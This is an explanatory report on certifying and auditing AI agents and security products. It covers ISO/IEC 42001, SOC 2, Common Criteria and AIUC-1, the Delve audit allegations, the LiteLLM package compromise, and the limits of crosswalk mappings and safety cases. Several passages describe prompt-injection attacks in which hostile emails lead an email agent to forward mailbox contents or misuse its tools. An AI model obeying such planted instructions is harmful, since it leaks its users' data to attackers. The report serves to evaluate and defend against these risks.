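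National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States, check the certifiers. According to ISO (2025), the standard ISO/IEC 42006 has added AI-specific rules to the general ones for certifiers since July 2025. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) lists conflicts of interest and the auditors' technical competence among its topics.

SOC 2 is a report rather than a certificate, though companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". An accounting firm examines a service company's controls, which are procedures such as removing a former employee's access to customer data. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these examinations, and US states license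 the accountants.

Type 2 auditors usually work from samples. Suppose a company changed 1,000 access permissions during the year. The auditor draws 25 at random and finds that a manager approved every one. By the formula for clean trials, up to about 11% of the 1,000 changes could still have lacked approval.

A Common Criteria evaluation covers one version of a product in a stated configuration. A document called the security target lists the product's security functions, the threats it should withstand and the assumptions made about its surroundings. A laboratory studies the design, repeats some of the developer's tests and looks for weaknesses. It does this in more depth at higher assurance levels.

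AIUC-1 is the newest of the four and the only one written for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six domains, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An auditor reviews the evidence for the controls, and AIUC itself tests the agent.

| | What it covers | Who sets the scope | What the examiner samples | How long it lasts | Who oversees the examiner |
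|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's system for managing AI | The organisation; the certificate states it | Records, staff and sites | Three years, with yearly audits | National accreditation bodies |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The design of controls on one date | The company, in its description of the system | Documents and settings on that date | No formal expiry; buyers usually want a recent one | AICPA rules and state licensing |
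| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and working of controls over a period | The same | Records from across the period | The same | The same |
| Common Criteria | One product version and configuration | The developer, in the security target | Design documents, developer's tests, possible attacks | Usually five years | A national scheme, which also issues or approves the certificate |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent and the controls around it | The vendor | Evidence for the controls, and adversarial tests | One year, with tests at least every three months | AIUC |

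### A managed process and a measured property

Two email vendors could hold identical ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and sell agents of very different quality. Suppose the first finds that its agent follows instructions in one hostile email in 1,000 and delays the release until it has fixed the problem. The second finds that its agent does so for one in 20, and its managers accept the risk in writing because few customers have complained. Both vendors have assessed a risk, assigned someone to it and recorded a decision. The standard sets no maximum failure rate, so the second agent's rate doesn't by itself disqualify its vendor from certification.

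The certificate still gives the buyer some information. A company that has to record incidents and review its risks is probably more likely to notice an attack than one that does neither. But this is a prediction based on what good management usually achieves, and nobody tested it by measuring the agent.

SOC 2 comes a little closer to a measurement, because the auditor in a Type 2 audit checks what people did. If the control is "engineers test every new version against hostile emails", the auditor can confirm that the tests took place but needn't judge whether the emails were a good test.

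Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001, which applies across an organisation, with AIUC-1, which applies to a particular use of an agent. Schellman, the first audit firm authorised for AIUC-1, recommends having both. It has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells both, but Zeltser gives buyers similar advice.

### What AIUC-1 tests

The AIUC-1 process starts with a decision about which agents to assess. In Schellman's account, AIUC then looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and helps the vendor close them. Next, AIUC attacks the agent to test for harmful outputs, leaked data, unsafe use of tools, invented facts and obedience to hostile instructions. Finally, an independent auditor reviews the evidence. The process typically takes four to eight weeks.

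Sensiba, another audit firm in the scheme, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says the certificate is valid for 12 months, provided technical testing takes place at least every three months. A vendor that updates its agent weekly would still release about 13 versions between retests.

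For the email agent, this would be much more relevant evidence than ISO/IEC 42001 could provide, because somebody other than the vendor would have sent it hostile messages. The buyer would still need to know which agent was tested, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and the vendor chooses what to certify. Zeltser warns that the vendor also chooses which tools, data flows and setting to include. For example, the email vendor could certify an agent that only drafts replies and sell one that also forwards mail.

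KPMG (2026) announced in August that aIQ Capture, a product that interviews KPMG's staff by voice and collects their expertise, had earned AIUC-1 certification after more than 900 technical tests. The certificate covers only this product, though the headline, about the first Big Four firm with a certified AI capability, might suggest to a client that it covers KPMG's other AI tools. A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that the certification is "evidence of rigor" and doesn't eliminate risk.

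If the agent passed all 900 independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate on inputs like those tested would be 0.33%. To rely on that bound, the buyer would have to know that the agent passed every test and that the tests weren't variations on a few ideas. Zeltser notes that documents alone, with no tests, can satisfy certain judgement-based controls in the safety and society domains.

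AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps vendors prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificate makes available. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

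AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business. This is reasonable, and most certifiers have no such stake, but the incentive applies only to agents that AIUC has insured and to harm that leads to a claim. The insurer loses nothing, for example, if an agent leaks a stranger's private letter and the stranger never finds out.

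Preparing vendors for certification may teach them to pass AIUC's tests in particular. AIUC could reduce this risk by leaving some of its test attacks out of the preparation.

The scheme may be gaining a second sponsor. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the accountants' institute (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents in October 2026. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk these systems pose. If the AICPA also takes over some of the decisions about who may audit, vendors and buyers will no longer have to depend on AIUC alone for those decisions.

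### Genuine certificates that people over-read

In October 2002, Windows 2000 earned a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4, a fairly high level for a commercial operating system. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, examined the requirements behind the certificate in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. Microsoft had used a standard set of requirements, the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and aims to stop inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security.

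Shapiro explained that the certificate gave no assurance for a computer connected to the internet, used for email, or running software from a developer whom the owner didn't fully trust. That excluded most computers running Windows. He accepted that the evaluators had done their work, and concluded that buyers could be fairly confident that Windows 2000 met an inadequate set of requirements. A certificate for an email agent would have the same problem if it assumed that every sender is a friendly colleague.

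The 2017 flaw known as ROCA was different because it was in what the evaluators had examined. Infineon, a German chip maker, supplied a software library that generated RSA keys on its security chips. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can work them out can impersonate the key's owner. Evaluators had certified products containing the library under the Common Criteria at EAL5+.

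To generate keys quickly on a small chip, the library chose only primes p of the form

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of many small primes, and k and a are random. For the shortest keys in the researchers' study, each prime was 256 bits long but had only about 99 bits of randomness. The pattern carried over to the public key, so an attacker could recognise a vulnerable key at once and then exploit the structure to recover the primes. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, who published the attack in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), estimated that a 2048-bit key would take at most about 140 years on a single processor core. An attacker could divide that work among thousands of cores. Estonia had to deal with some 750,000 affected identity cards.

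The researchers found the flaw by studying the library's output, without access to its source code. Their work grew out of an earlier study in which members of the group generated keys with many products and looked for statistical patterns. The evaluators had better access but missed the flaw. Nemec and colleagues blamed secrecy for part of the delay, because few people can look for faults in a closed design, even when experts have certified it.

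A system can also change after it is certified. The American retailer Target passed an assessment against the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013, according to its chief executive. In November, attackers installed malicious software on its tills and stole about 40 million card numbers over the following weeks. Even a perfect examination of the tills in September could not have detected software installed later.

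A Visa executive said in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found to comply with the card standard at the time of the breach. If that was right, the standard may be very effective, but investigators can also nearly always find some lapse at a large company after a breach, which lets a defender of the standard say that the certificate no longer applied. Customers who relied on the certificate before the breach had no way of knowing that.

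Legitimate updates cause the same problem. A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product, so a customer may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version that nobody has evaluated. The repaired version is usually safer. An AI vendor may replace the model inside its product several times a year, and the new model can behave differently in ways that a list of code changes would not show.

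### Delve and the possibility that nobody checked

All of this assumes that the examiner did the work. In March 2026, an anonymous author accused Delve, a US startup that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits, of bypassing that work for hundreds of customers. The author, DeepDelver (2026), says in *Delve* that their employer was one of those customers. According to the author, an email told a few hundred clients that a spreadsheet linking to clients' confidential audit reports had been publicly accessible, and several of them then pooled what they knew.

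The central allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' test procedures, conclusions and reports before any auditor reviewed the evidence, and that the audit firms signed them. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki's summary of the post, the author analysed 493 or 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and found them essentially identical.

In DeepDelver's account of the preparation, the platform let customers click to accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, three prewritten "security incidents" for a simulation and ten default risks for the risk assessment. Before the author's company had done any of the work, a public page listed it as having security measures in place, including a penetration test (a simulated break-in) and data-recovery exercises.

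If this is accurate, the reports lacked the independence that gives a SOC 2 report its value. The examiner must be independent of the company and of whoever helped it set up its controls, and must design the tests and form the conclusions itself. If someone else wrote the conclusions in advance, the report is self-reported evidence, even though an auditor signed it.

Delve denies the allegations. According to TechInformed, it said on 20 March that it doesn't conduct audits or issue "fake" reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, and that customers may bring their own auditor. Four days later it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates.

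Templates could explain much of the similarity between the leaked reports, since every SOC 2 report addresses the same criteria and auditors reuse standard wording about their duties. Templates less easily explain identical descriptions of different companies' systems, or identical results from tests of different companies' records. A reviewer could settle much of the dispute by comparing those parts of the reports and checking when each conclusion was written and when the auditor received the evidence.

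DeepDelver, who wrote the account, is an anonymous and dissatisfied customer, which also matters in weighing it. DeepDelver admits that their company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. This admission makes the account more believable in one respect, because it is embarrassing to make. It also suggests that some customers had reason to know how little checking was done.

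Delve faced some consequences without any official finding. Inc. reported that several customers had announced they were moving to Delve's rivals. According to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*, Delve's chief operating officer wrote that the company had "parted ways" with Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed it.

Delve is also a defendant in a proposed federal class action. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* reports that five job applicants and workers are suing the recruiting company Mercor, along with Delve and LiteLLM as its vendors, for negligently failing to protect personal data. A complaint contains only one side's claims, and a court must approve a class action before it can cover everyone affected. Neither this complaint nor the Substack post is a finding that Delve fabricated anything.

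### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM makes open-source software that lets a program use language models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, four days after Delve's denial, attackers compromised LiteLLM's package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 contained code that stole passwords and keys for cloud services. Programmers noticed the code because a mistake in it crashed their machines.

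Press reports that LiteLLM held certifications arranged through Delve have reasonable support. LiteLLM stated on its website that it was certified under SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, the standard for managing information security. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report of 26 March that Delve had handled this work. Apostol gives the same account in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*, though the reports may share a source. LiteLLM announced on 30 March that it would seek both certifications again, but didn't name Delve in the announcement.

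The attack doesn't prove that the certifications were fraudulent, or that a better audit would have prevented it. Investigators suspect that it began with an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that many software projects use. A careful SOC 2 auditor might have asked who could publish a new version and how LiteLLM chose the tools it depended on, but might equally have found those controls satisfactory.

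The attack also shows why scope matters, whatever an investigation of Delve finds. People who installed LiteLLM from PyPI during about five hours received the malicious code. Users of the company's official Docker image (a packaged copy of the software) and its cloud service did not, because both used fixed, safe versions of their components, according to Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon*. A clean report on the cloud service could therefore have been correct without helping the people who were attacked.

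Programmers who downloaded LiteLLM's free package might have found it hard to check what its certifications covered. They could read the claim of certification, but LiteLLM offered the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 reports, which gave the scope, on request under its enterprise plan.

### What certificates are good for

Certificates can still be useful despite the allegations about Delve. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a commentary for companies that rely on such reports, says the alleged practices are probably not the norm and that SOC 2 is valuable when auditors carry it out properly. It recommends asking which services a report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. It also suggests asking about a record of zero incidents across hundreds of organisations.

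Without certificates, each large customer would have to inspect each vendor. A vendor with 200 such customers would face 200 inspections, most of them covering the same questions, and small customers would get no inspection. One competent examination against common criteria saves most of that work. The common criteria also let a buyer compare two vendors' SOC 2 reports by their exceptions, the cases where the auditor found that a control had failed.

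Certification also requires a company to have some organization. To get a proper ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the email vendor must name someone responsible for AI risk and write down how it handles incidents, which young companies often haven't done. This should make it easier for a customer to report a hostile email and get an answer, though it won't stop the email itself.

A certificate also makes its signer accountable. An accountant who signs a SOC 2 report makes specific, dated statements and can lose their licence for signing without doing the work. This only partly protects buyers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that relied on certifications later found to be flawed may bear the liability.

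### Do certified products and firms fare better?

ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023 and AIUC-1 from 2025, so both are too new to show whether certified AI systems cause less harm. The evidence on older certificates is mixed.

*sec-certs* (Janovsky and colleagues, 2024) used software to match thousands of Common Criteria certificates with a public database of security flaws. It found that particular security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe flaws in certified products. This suggests that the content of an evaluation matters, but the association can't show that the requirements caused the difference. Companies that accept demanding requirements may build better products anyway, and researchers look harder for flaws in some products than in others.

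The British government reports that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92% fewer cyber-insurance claims. The controls may not account for the whole difference, because companies that adopt the scheme are likely to be more careful in other ways.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman checked websites that displayed privacy seals against separate safety ratings. Sites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. TRUSTe did little to verify its applicants, and a seal that is easy to get appeals most to sites that need to look honest. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements appeared to be a slightly positive sign of trustworthiness.

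The best evidence on how to make audits honest comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there had been choosing and paying their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Working with the state's environmental regulator, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

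The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Chimney smoke is also easier to remeasure than an agent's resistance to attack. But AIUC-1 and SOC 2 both let the vendor choose its auditor, and someone could try the Gujarat arrangement on either, starting with repeat tests on a random sample of certified agents.

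## What is lost when tests are mapped onto a standard?

Companies usually run one set of tests and use a mapping, or crosswalk, to show which items in each law, standard or customer questionnaire the results relate to. The email vendor's "10 out of 10" comes from a mapping between its test categories and a public list of risks. A mapping can save a lot of work, but most show only that two items are linked. Readers tend to take the link as proof that the tests satisfy the requirement.

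### How specialists make a mapping

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes how NIST wants people to link other documents to its cybersecurity and privacy publications. The mapper first writes down who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of items it links, in which direction, and how complete it will be. She then chooses a set of relationship types, compares the items pair by pair, and records a reason for each link. Other specialists review a sample, which reduces the effect of one person's bias.

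Many mappings omit most of this. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a table that links a standard's "identity governance" control to NIST's control for managing user accounts. A reader can't tell from the table whether the two are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they merely overlap. The table helps people find relevant passages, but they still have to read both documents to understand the link.

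A less detailed mapping can look more complete. NIST's main catalogue of security controls has 20 families, each containing several controls. A vendor that maps its tests to families could fill every row with one test per family and leave most of the individual controls untested.

### What a filled cell can mean

Suppose a framework requires that an email agent never disclose customer data to outsiders. The vendor could put the same tick next to this requirement for any of four reasons:

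- Same topic: the vendor's manual has a chapter on data leaks.
- Partial overlap: the vendor tests whether the agent forwards mail to outside addresses, but not whether it pastes private text into replies.
- Support: an approved-address list makes disclosure less likely.
- Satisfaction: someone has shown that the agent meets the requirement in the conditions where customers use it.

NIST's relationship types make some of these differences visible. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

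| Relationship | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related (a "concept crosswalk") | A link of unstated kind | Hostile-email tests and "AI security" |
| Supports: example of | One way to achieve the other item, which is also achievable without it | An approved-address list and "prevent data leaks" |
| Supports: integral to | A necessary part of the other item | Removing former employees' access and "control who can use the agent" |
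| Supports: precedes | A prerequisite that is not itself part of the other item | Listing the company's AI agents and assessing the risks of each |
| Is supported by | The same relationship, read from the other end | "Prevent data leaks" and an approved-address list |
| Identical | Exactly the same words | "Log every tool call" in two frameworks |
| Equivalent | The same meaning in different words | "Log every tool call" and "record each use of a tool" |
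| Contrary | At least one element of each contradicts the other | "Keep all transcripts for a year" and "delete transcripts after 30 days" |
| Subset of | The second item contains all of the first and more | "Test hostile emails" and "test hostile emails and attachments" |
| Superset of | The first item contains all of the second and more | The same pair in reverse order |
| Intersects with | They overlap, but each has something the other lacks | "Test emails and attachments" and "test attachments and calendar invitations" |
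| Equal | The same content, though not necessarily the same words | "Test before each release" and "release no version without testing it" |
| Parent-child | One item's place under another in a hierarchy | "Security" and "hostile-email tests" listed beneath it |
| No relationship | No link, or one too weak to record | Hostile-email tests and a data centre's energy use |

For the types that compare content (subset, superset, intersects and equal), the mapper also states whether she compared the wording, the meaning or the results of carrying out the two items. That choice can change which type applies. NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks contain nearly identical sentences about managing credentials, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use the two words for the same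 people.

None of these types quite means "satisfies". One item supports another if it helps to achieve it "in whole or in part", so the label applies both to tests that fully achieve a requirement and to tests that achieve only a small part of it. "Equal" and "superset of" come closer, because a company that fully meets a requirement also meets any requirement contained in it. But these labels compare two texts and provide no evidence about a product. A mapper can correctly label two requirements to test before each release as equal even if the vendor no longer meets either.

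### From "touched" to "safe"

The email vendor must make four inferences to conclude from a filled cell that its agent is safe, and each one needs evidence that the mapping doesn't contain.

| Inference | How it can fail | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A test touches the risk, so the risk is covered | The harm can arise in ways nobody tested | A list of the ways it can arise, and enough independent tests of each |
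| The risk is covered, so the control works | The attacks were weak, or something other than the control stopped them | The same attacks with the control off, and new attacks designed to beat it |
| The control works, so the standard is met | The standard has other requirements | An assessment against all of them, for this system and period |
| The standard is met, so the system is safe | The standard omits a harm or assumes milder conditions | Evidence that its requirements are enough where customers use the agent |

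The vendor's 40 clean trials in a category are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7.2%, but a single clean trial, which is consistent with a rate of up to 95%, would have filled the same cell.

The second inference can fail even when the attacks are strong. Suppose the vendor credits its approved-address list with stopping all 40 attacks, but the model refused every one, so the agent never tried to send anything and the list was never used. The vendor later switches to a cheaper model that follows instructions in hostile emails, and discovers that an engineer had misconfigured the list from the start. A direct test of the list would have made the agent try to send an email to an unapproved address.

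For the third, a working address list does not replace the policies, responsibilities and internal audits that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The fourth failed for Windows 2000, which met requirements written on the assumption that users would be friendly.

Doubts about each step add up. If a buyer gives each of the four inferences an 80% chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has only a 41% chance of holding. The agent might still be safe, but the buyer would need some other reason to think so.

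### Why links don't carry across several mappings

Vendors can also join mappings end to end. If one table links their tests to framework B, and another links B to framework C, it is tempting to claim credit under C. Suppose three frameworks each have one item containing two duties:

| Duty | Framework A: agent testing | Framework B: incident handling | Framework C: staff training |
|---|---|---|---|
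| Attack the agent with hostile emails | Yes | | |
| Log every incident | Yes | Yes | |
| Train staff to respond to incidents | | Yes | Yes |
| Keep training records | | | Yes |

If one set of requirements, A, maps onto B, and B maps onto C, it doesn't follow that A maps onto C. Suppose A overlaps with B because both require a log, and B overlaps with C because both require training. A and C can still have nothing in common. The same problem arises when the relationship is "supports" rather than "overlaps with". Even if doing everything in A achieves half of B, and doing everything in B achieves half of C, a company that does everything in A can still have done nothing towards C.

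Recording the percentages wouldn't solve the problem. If A instead required staff training and training records, it would still achieve half of B, but it would achieve all of C. "Half of B" and "half of B's successor" are therefore compatible with A achieving anything from none of C to all of it.

Some relationships carry across from one mapping to the next. If A contains everything in B, and B contains everything in C, then A contains everything in C, provided that both mappers compared the same thing and read B in the same way. But Scarfone and colleagues warn that relationship types are unlikely to mean exactly the same thing in different mappings, because each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions. They caution against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

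The problem is likely to come up wherever many documents link to a common one. NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024) describes a scheme for expressing such links in a standard form, intended to connect many sources through NIST's own publications. Two documents that link to the same NIST item can seem to match even if each overlaps with a different part of it.

Simplifying a mapping also loses information. Anyone can turn a detailed mapping into a plain crosswalk by deleting the relationship types, but restoring them requires a specialist to compare the items again. Even when the types are kept, software can't convert "intersects with" into "supports", because an overlap doesn't show whether one item helps to achieve the other.

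### The OWASP list and AIUC-1

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software security faults, published the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who led the project, explain that within a year generative AI had developed from chatbots into agents that plan and act on their own. The ten risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, include the hijacking of an agent's goals, misuse of its tools, abuse of its privileges, poisoning of its memory, and failures that spread between agents.

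OWASP says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to its Top 10, and calls the list a "clear starting point" for reducing risk. It is a list of dangers with guidance on handling them, so "meets the OWASP Top 10" has no clear meaning.

If this is the public list the email vendor used, a buyer should ask how its tests covered 10 out of 10 risks. A hostile email that gets the agent to forward invoices involves at least two of them, goal hijacking and tool misuse, so one attack can count towards both. Other risks are hard to test by email. ASI04 concerns tampered components, such as a malicious software package that an agent downloads, and sending the agent messages won't show whether it would notice one. Insecure communication between agents doesn't arise if the agent works alone. Perhaps the vendor ran other kinds of tests, or counted an email *about* a software update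 as a supply-chain attack. A list that marked eight risks as tested, one as "not tested" and one as "not applicable" might well be more informative than one that marked all ten as tested.

OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), a crosswalk dated 25 May, links this list to AIUC-1, the certification standard for AI agents. Someone preparing for AIUC-1 can look up the risks related to each requirement, and someone worried about a risk can find the related requirements.

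Mapping requirements to risks can hide gaps that mapping risks to requirements would show. Suppose a standard has 50 requirements, all about goal hijacking, which is one of ten listed risks. A table with one row per requirement looks complete because every row links to a risk, but a table with one row per risk has nine empty rows.

OWASP found eight priority areas in which AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements. Its summary names five themes among them:

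- Agent identity, which concerns how an agent proves which agent it is and on whose behalf it acts.
- Runtime containment, or limits on what an agent can do while it is running.
- Architectural monitoring, which roughly means watching the whole arrangement of agents and tools as well as individual outputs.
- Supply chain attestation, meaning evidence of where components came from and that nobody has altered them.
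- Schema controls, which are checks on the structured descriptions that tell an agent what a tool does and what input it accepts.

An agent could therefore meet every AIUC-1 requirement and still be poorly protected against some of the risks OWASP lists. AIUC can revise its standard, so a buyer should check which version the crosswalk and the certificate refer to.

A crosswalk like this also has to link AIUC-1's requirements to OWASP's risks. NIST's types describe how one item helps to achieve another, so the mapper first has to restate each risk as a goal, and can choose one that is easy or hard to meet. The entry for goal hijacking could become "the agent has a defence against goal hijacking" or "no hostile email changes what the agent is trying to do". A requirement to install a filter might satisfy the first goal but only support the second.

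In September, OWASP (2026) presented a broader crosswalk that links its generative AI guidance to established security, risk and compliance frameworks. This should help people move between documents, but it also makes it easier to build chains like the one from A to C.

### What vendors' coverage statements show

On 10 December 2025, a day after OWASP's announcement, the security company Palo Alto Networks claimed to provide "mitigation coverage across all 10 OWASP Agentic AI risks" in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025), a blog post about its product Prisma AIRS. A table in the post lists capabilities for four of the risks, which the company calls representative examples, and the text links the product to a fifth, goal hijacking. The post doesn't discuss the other five individually.

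It also contains no test results, so a reader can't learn how many attacks the company tried, how many succeeded or which version it tested. On the AgentStripes scale, this would count as documentation, the weakest evidence that earns any credit.

Some of the listed capabilities wouldn't stop an attack by themselves. For tool misuse, Palo Alto Networks gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that someone tricks into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider, which is almost exactly the email agent's problem. One capability listed for this risk, a complete record of the agent's tool use, would help investigators after the leak but wouldn't prevent it. Another, validating and authorising every high-impact action, could prevent the leak if it works. Both count as "mitigation", so even if the claim is true, a buyer can't tell from it how much protection to expect.

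NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, says its TrustTest product "tests against all ten ASI categories pre-deployment". This is a claim about which tests the product runs, and it would still be true if a customer's agent failed them all.

The documentation of one open-source tool takes the opposite approach. *C1 Mapping* has a "No-Overclaim Rule", which forbids the developers from claiming more for a published check than the software can prove. That proof ranges from showing that certain fields exist in an agent's records to identifying suspicious sequences of behaviour. For goal hijacking, the tool can show only evidence of controls on the agent's goals, so the rule forbids describing the check as hijack detection. A tool like this will look worse than its competitors in a table that marks coverage with ticks, but its users will have a more accurate idea of what it does.

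### One set of checks, five frameworks

Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026), in *AI Trust OS*, describe software that automatically checks a company's computer systems and credits each result to every framework that its mapping links to the check. In a trial on 6 April 2026, it ran checks on eight services used by one company. Bandara and colleagues reported that a single run had validated "governance coverage" across five frameworks. Sorting the published results by framework gives a different impression:

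| Framework | Checks credited | Results |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | 6 | 2 passed, 1 partly passed, 3 failed |
| ISO 27001 | 1 | Failed |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2 | 1 failed, 1 warning |
| EU AI Act | 2 | Both failed |
| HIPAA, the US health-data law | 1 | Failed |

(The credits add up to more than eight because some checks count towards two frameworks.)

Only SOC 2 had any check that passed. An organisation could fail every check and still have full "coverage".

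Some of the links between tests and requirements are also weak. One check searched the logs of the company's AI applications for personal data and found, among other things, 43 email addresses and seven patterns that looked like Australian tax numbers. This is a privacy problem, but the system counts the check towards Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Logs without personal data wouldn't show that anyone could notice a bad decision or stop an AI system.

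The software similarly counts a check on file storage toward Article 10, which concerns the quality and management of the data used to develop high-risk systems. The check found a publicly accessible, unencrypted store. If the company had encrypted the store and closed it to the public, the check could have passed even if the training data in it was badly biased.

Other links make sense. A check of the company's login system found that its default policy allowed sessions of unlimited length and didn't enforce a second login factor for 91% of users. SOC 2 and HIPAA both have requirements on access control, so the company shouldn't have to investigate the same login policy twice. The run also found an AI model in production that was missing from the company's official inventory, which is useful to know whichever framework the finding is mapped to.

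Even when the links are good, mapping one test to five standards doesn't produce five pieces of evidence. If the test misreads a setting, the result is wrong under every standard that relies on it. A buyer who is reassured to see the same control under five standards may be relying on a single test.

A summary can also omit failed checks. In the system's design, a language model writes compliance documents from passed checks only, so a reader wouldn't learn how many checks had failed. In the trial, Bandara and colleagues gave the model the failed checks too, and its summary for executives highlighted the most serious ones. The trial covered a single company, and they leave longer studies of more organisations to future work.

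Srivastava presents the mapping for his R-BED method much more cautiously. It links the method to 51 of the 72 subcategories in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary set of outcomes for organisations that build or use AI. He describes these links as "relevant or partial" and says he claims neither coverage nor conformity.

The figure of 51 out of 72 describes which topics the method touches on and doesn't show that any company's system has passed a test. A marketing department could easily turn it into "71% compliant with NIST". Because the count combines relevant and partial links, someone could follow the whole method without fully achieving any of the 51 outcomes. Srivastava also points out that his method doesn't create the organisational governance the framework calls for, so a company would have to set that up by other means.

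### When mappings save work

Mappings are very useful for finding what is missing. Scarfone and colleagues list questions that a company can answer with a good mapping, such as which parts of a second standard it still has to address after meeting the first, what changed between two versions of a standard, and which security features it needs from its suppliers. Making a mapping can also improve the documents, because comparing them closely exposes ambiguous wording and duplicated requirements.

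Another question on their list is which requirements, across all of a company's obligations, a single assessment can validate. An auditor who has checked a sample of access permissions for SOC 2 may have done most of what another framework requires. A test can also be good evidence for a requirement if the requirement is specific enough. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a developer who maps test results for encryption software to the corresponding items in the US government's standard for such software.

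Reusing evidence is sound when both requirements concern the same fact about the same configured system and the evidence is strong enough for the second framework. If that framework requires an independent test, the vendor's own test of 400 attacks doesn't qualify, even if many tables cite it.

The evidence also has to be current. Bandara and colleagues give each result an expiry date 90 days after the check. This is better than no date, but a vendor could replace the model on the second day and keep citing the result for another 88 days. Srivastava therefore proposes recording the exact configuration and everything the evidence depends on, along with an expiry date, so that a change cancels only the evidence it affects. If the email vendor replaced its model, the results of the 400 attacks would lapse, but a review of the code that enforces the approved-address list could remain valid if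 that code and its settings stayed the same. If the company forgot to list a dependency, a change to it would leave outdated evidence in use.

If the version is current and the tests are described honestly, the email vendor could reuse its 400 results to answer any question about whether it tests its agent against hostile instructions. The results wouldn't show whether staff can stop the agent halfway through a task, even if a crosswalk lists both questions under "agent security".

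## How can a claim be worded to match its evidence?

A safety case supplies the reasoning that would make a test convincing, which a mapping from the test to a requirement leaves out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

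A safety case has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom, and an argument that connects them through smaller claims. The email vendor's top claim might be that version 4.2 of its agent, as customers run it, sends mailbox contents to an outside address in response to fewer than 2% of hostile emails. This depends on three smaller claims:

- The agent did so for fewer than 2% of the hostile emails in the tests.
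- Those emails were at least as hard to resist as the ones customers receive.
- Customers run the version and permissions that the vendor tested.

The vendor's 400 trials support only the first claim. The vendor would need reports of real attacks to support the second and customers' settings to support the third. Someone who reads "none of our 400 attacks succeeded" could easily miss that the other two claims have no support.

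A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt the claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. The vendor records each one next to the part it attacks, with a reply and a status:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring script can't see text that the agent pastes into a reply | The evidence | An engineer read all 400 replies and found no leaks | Answered |
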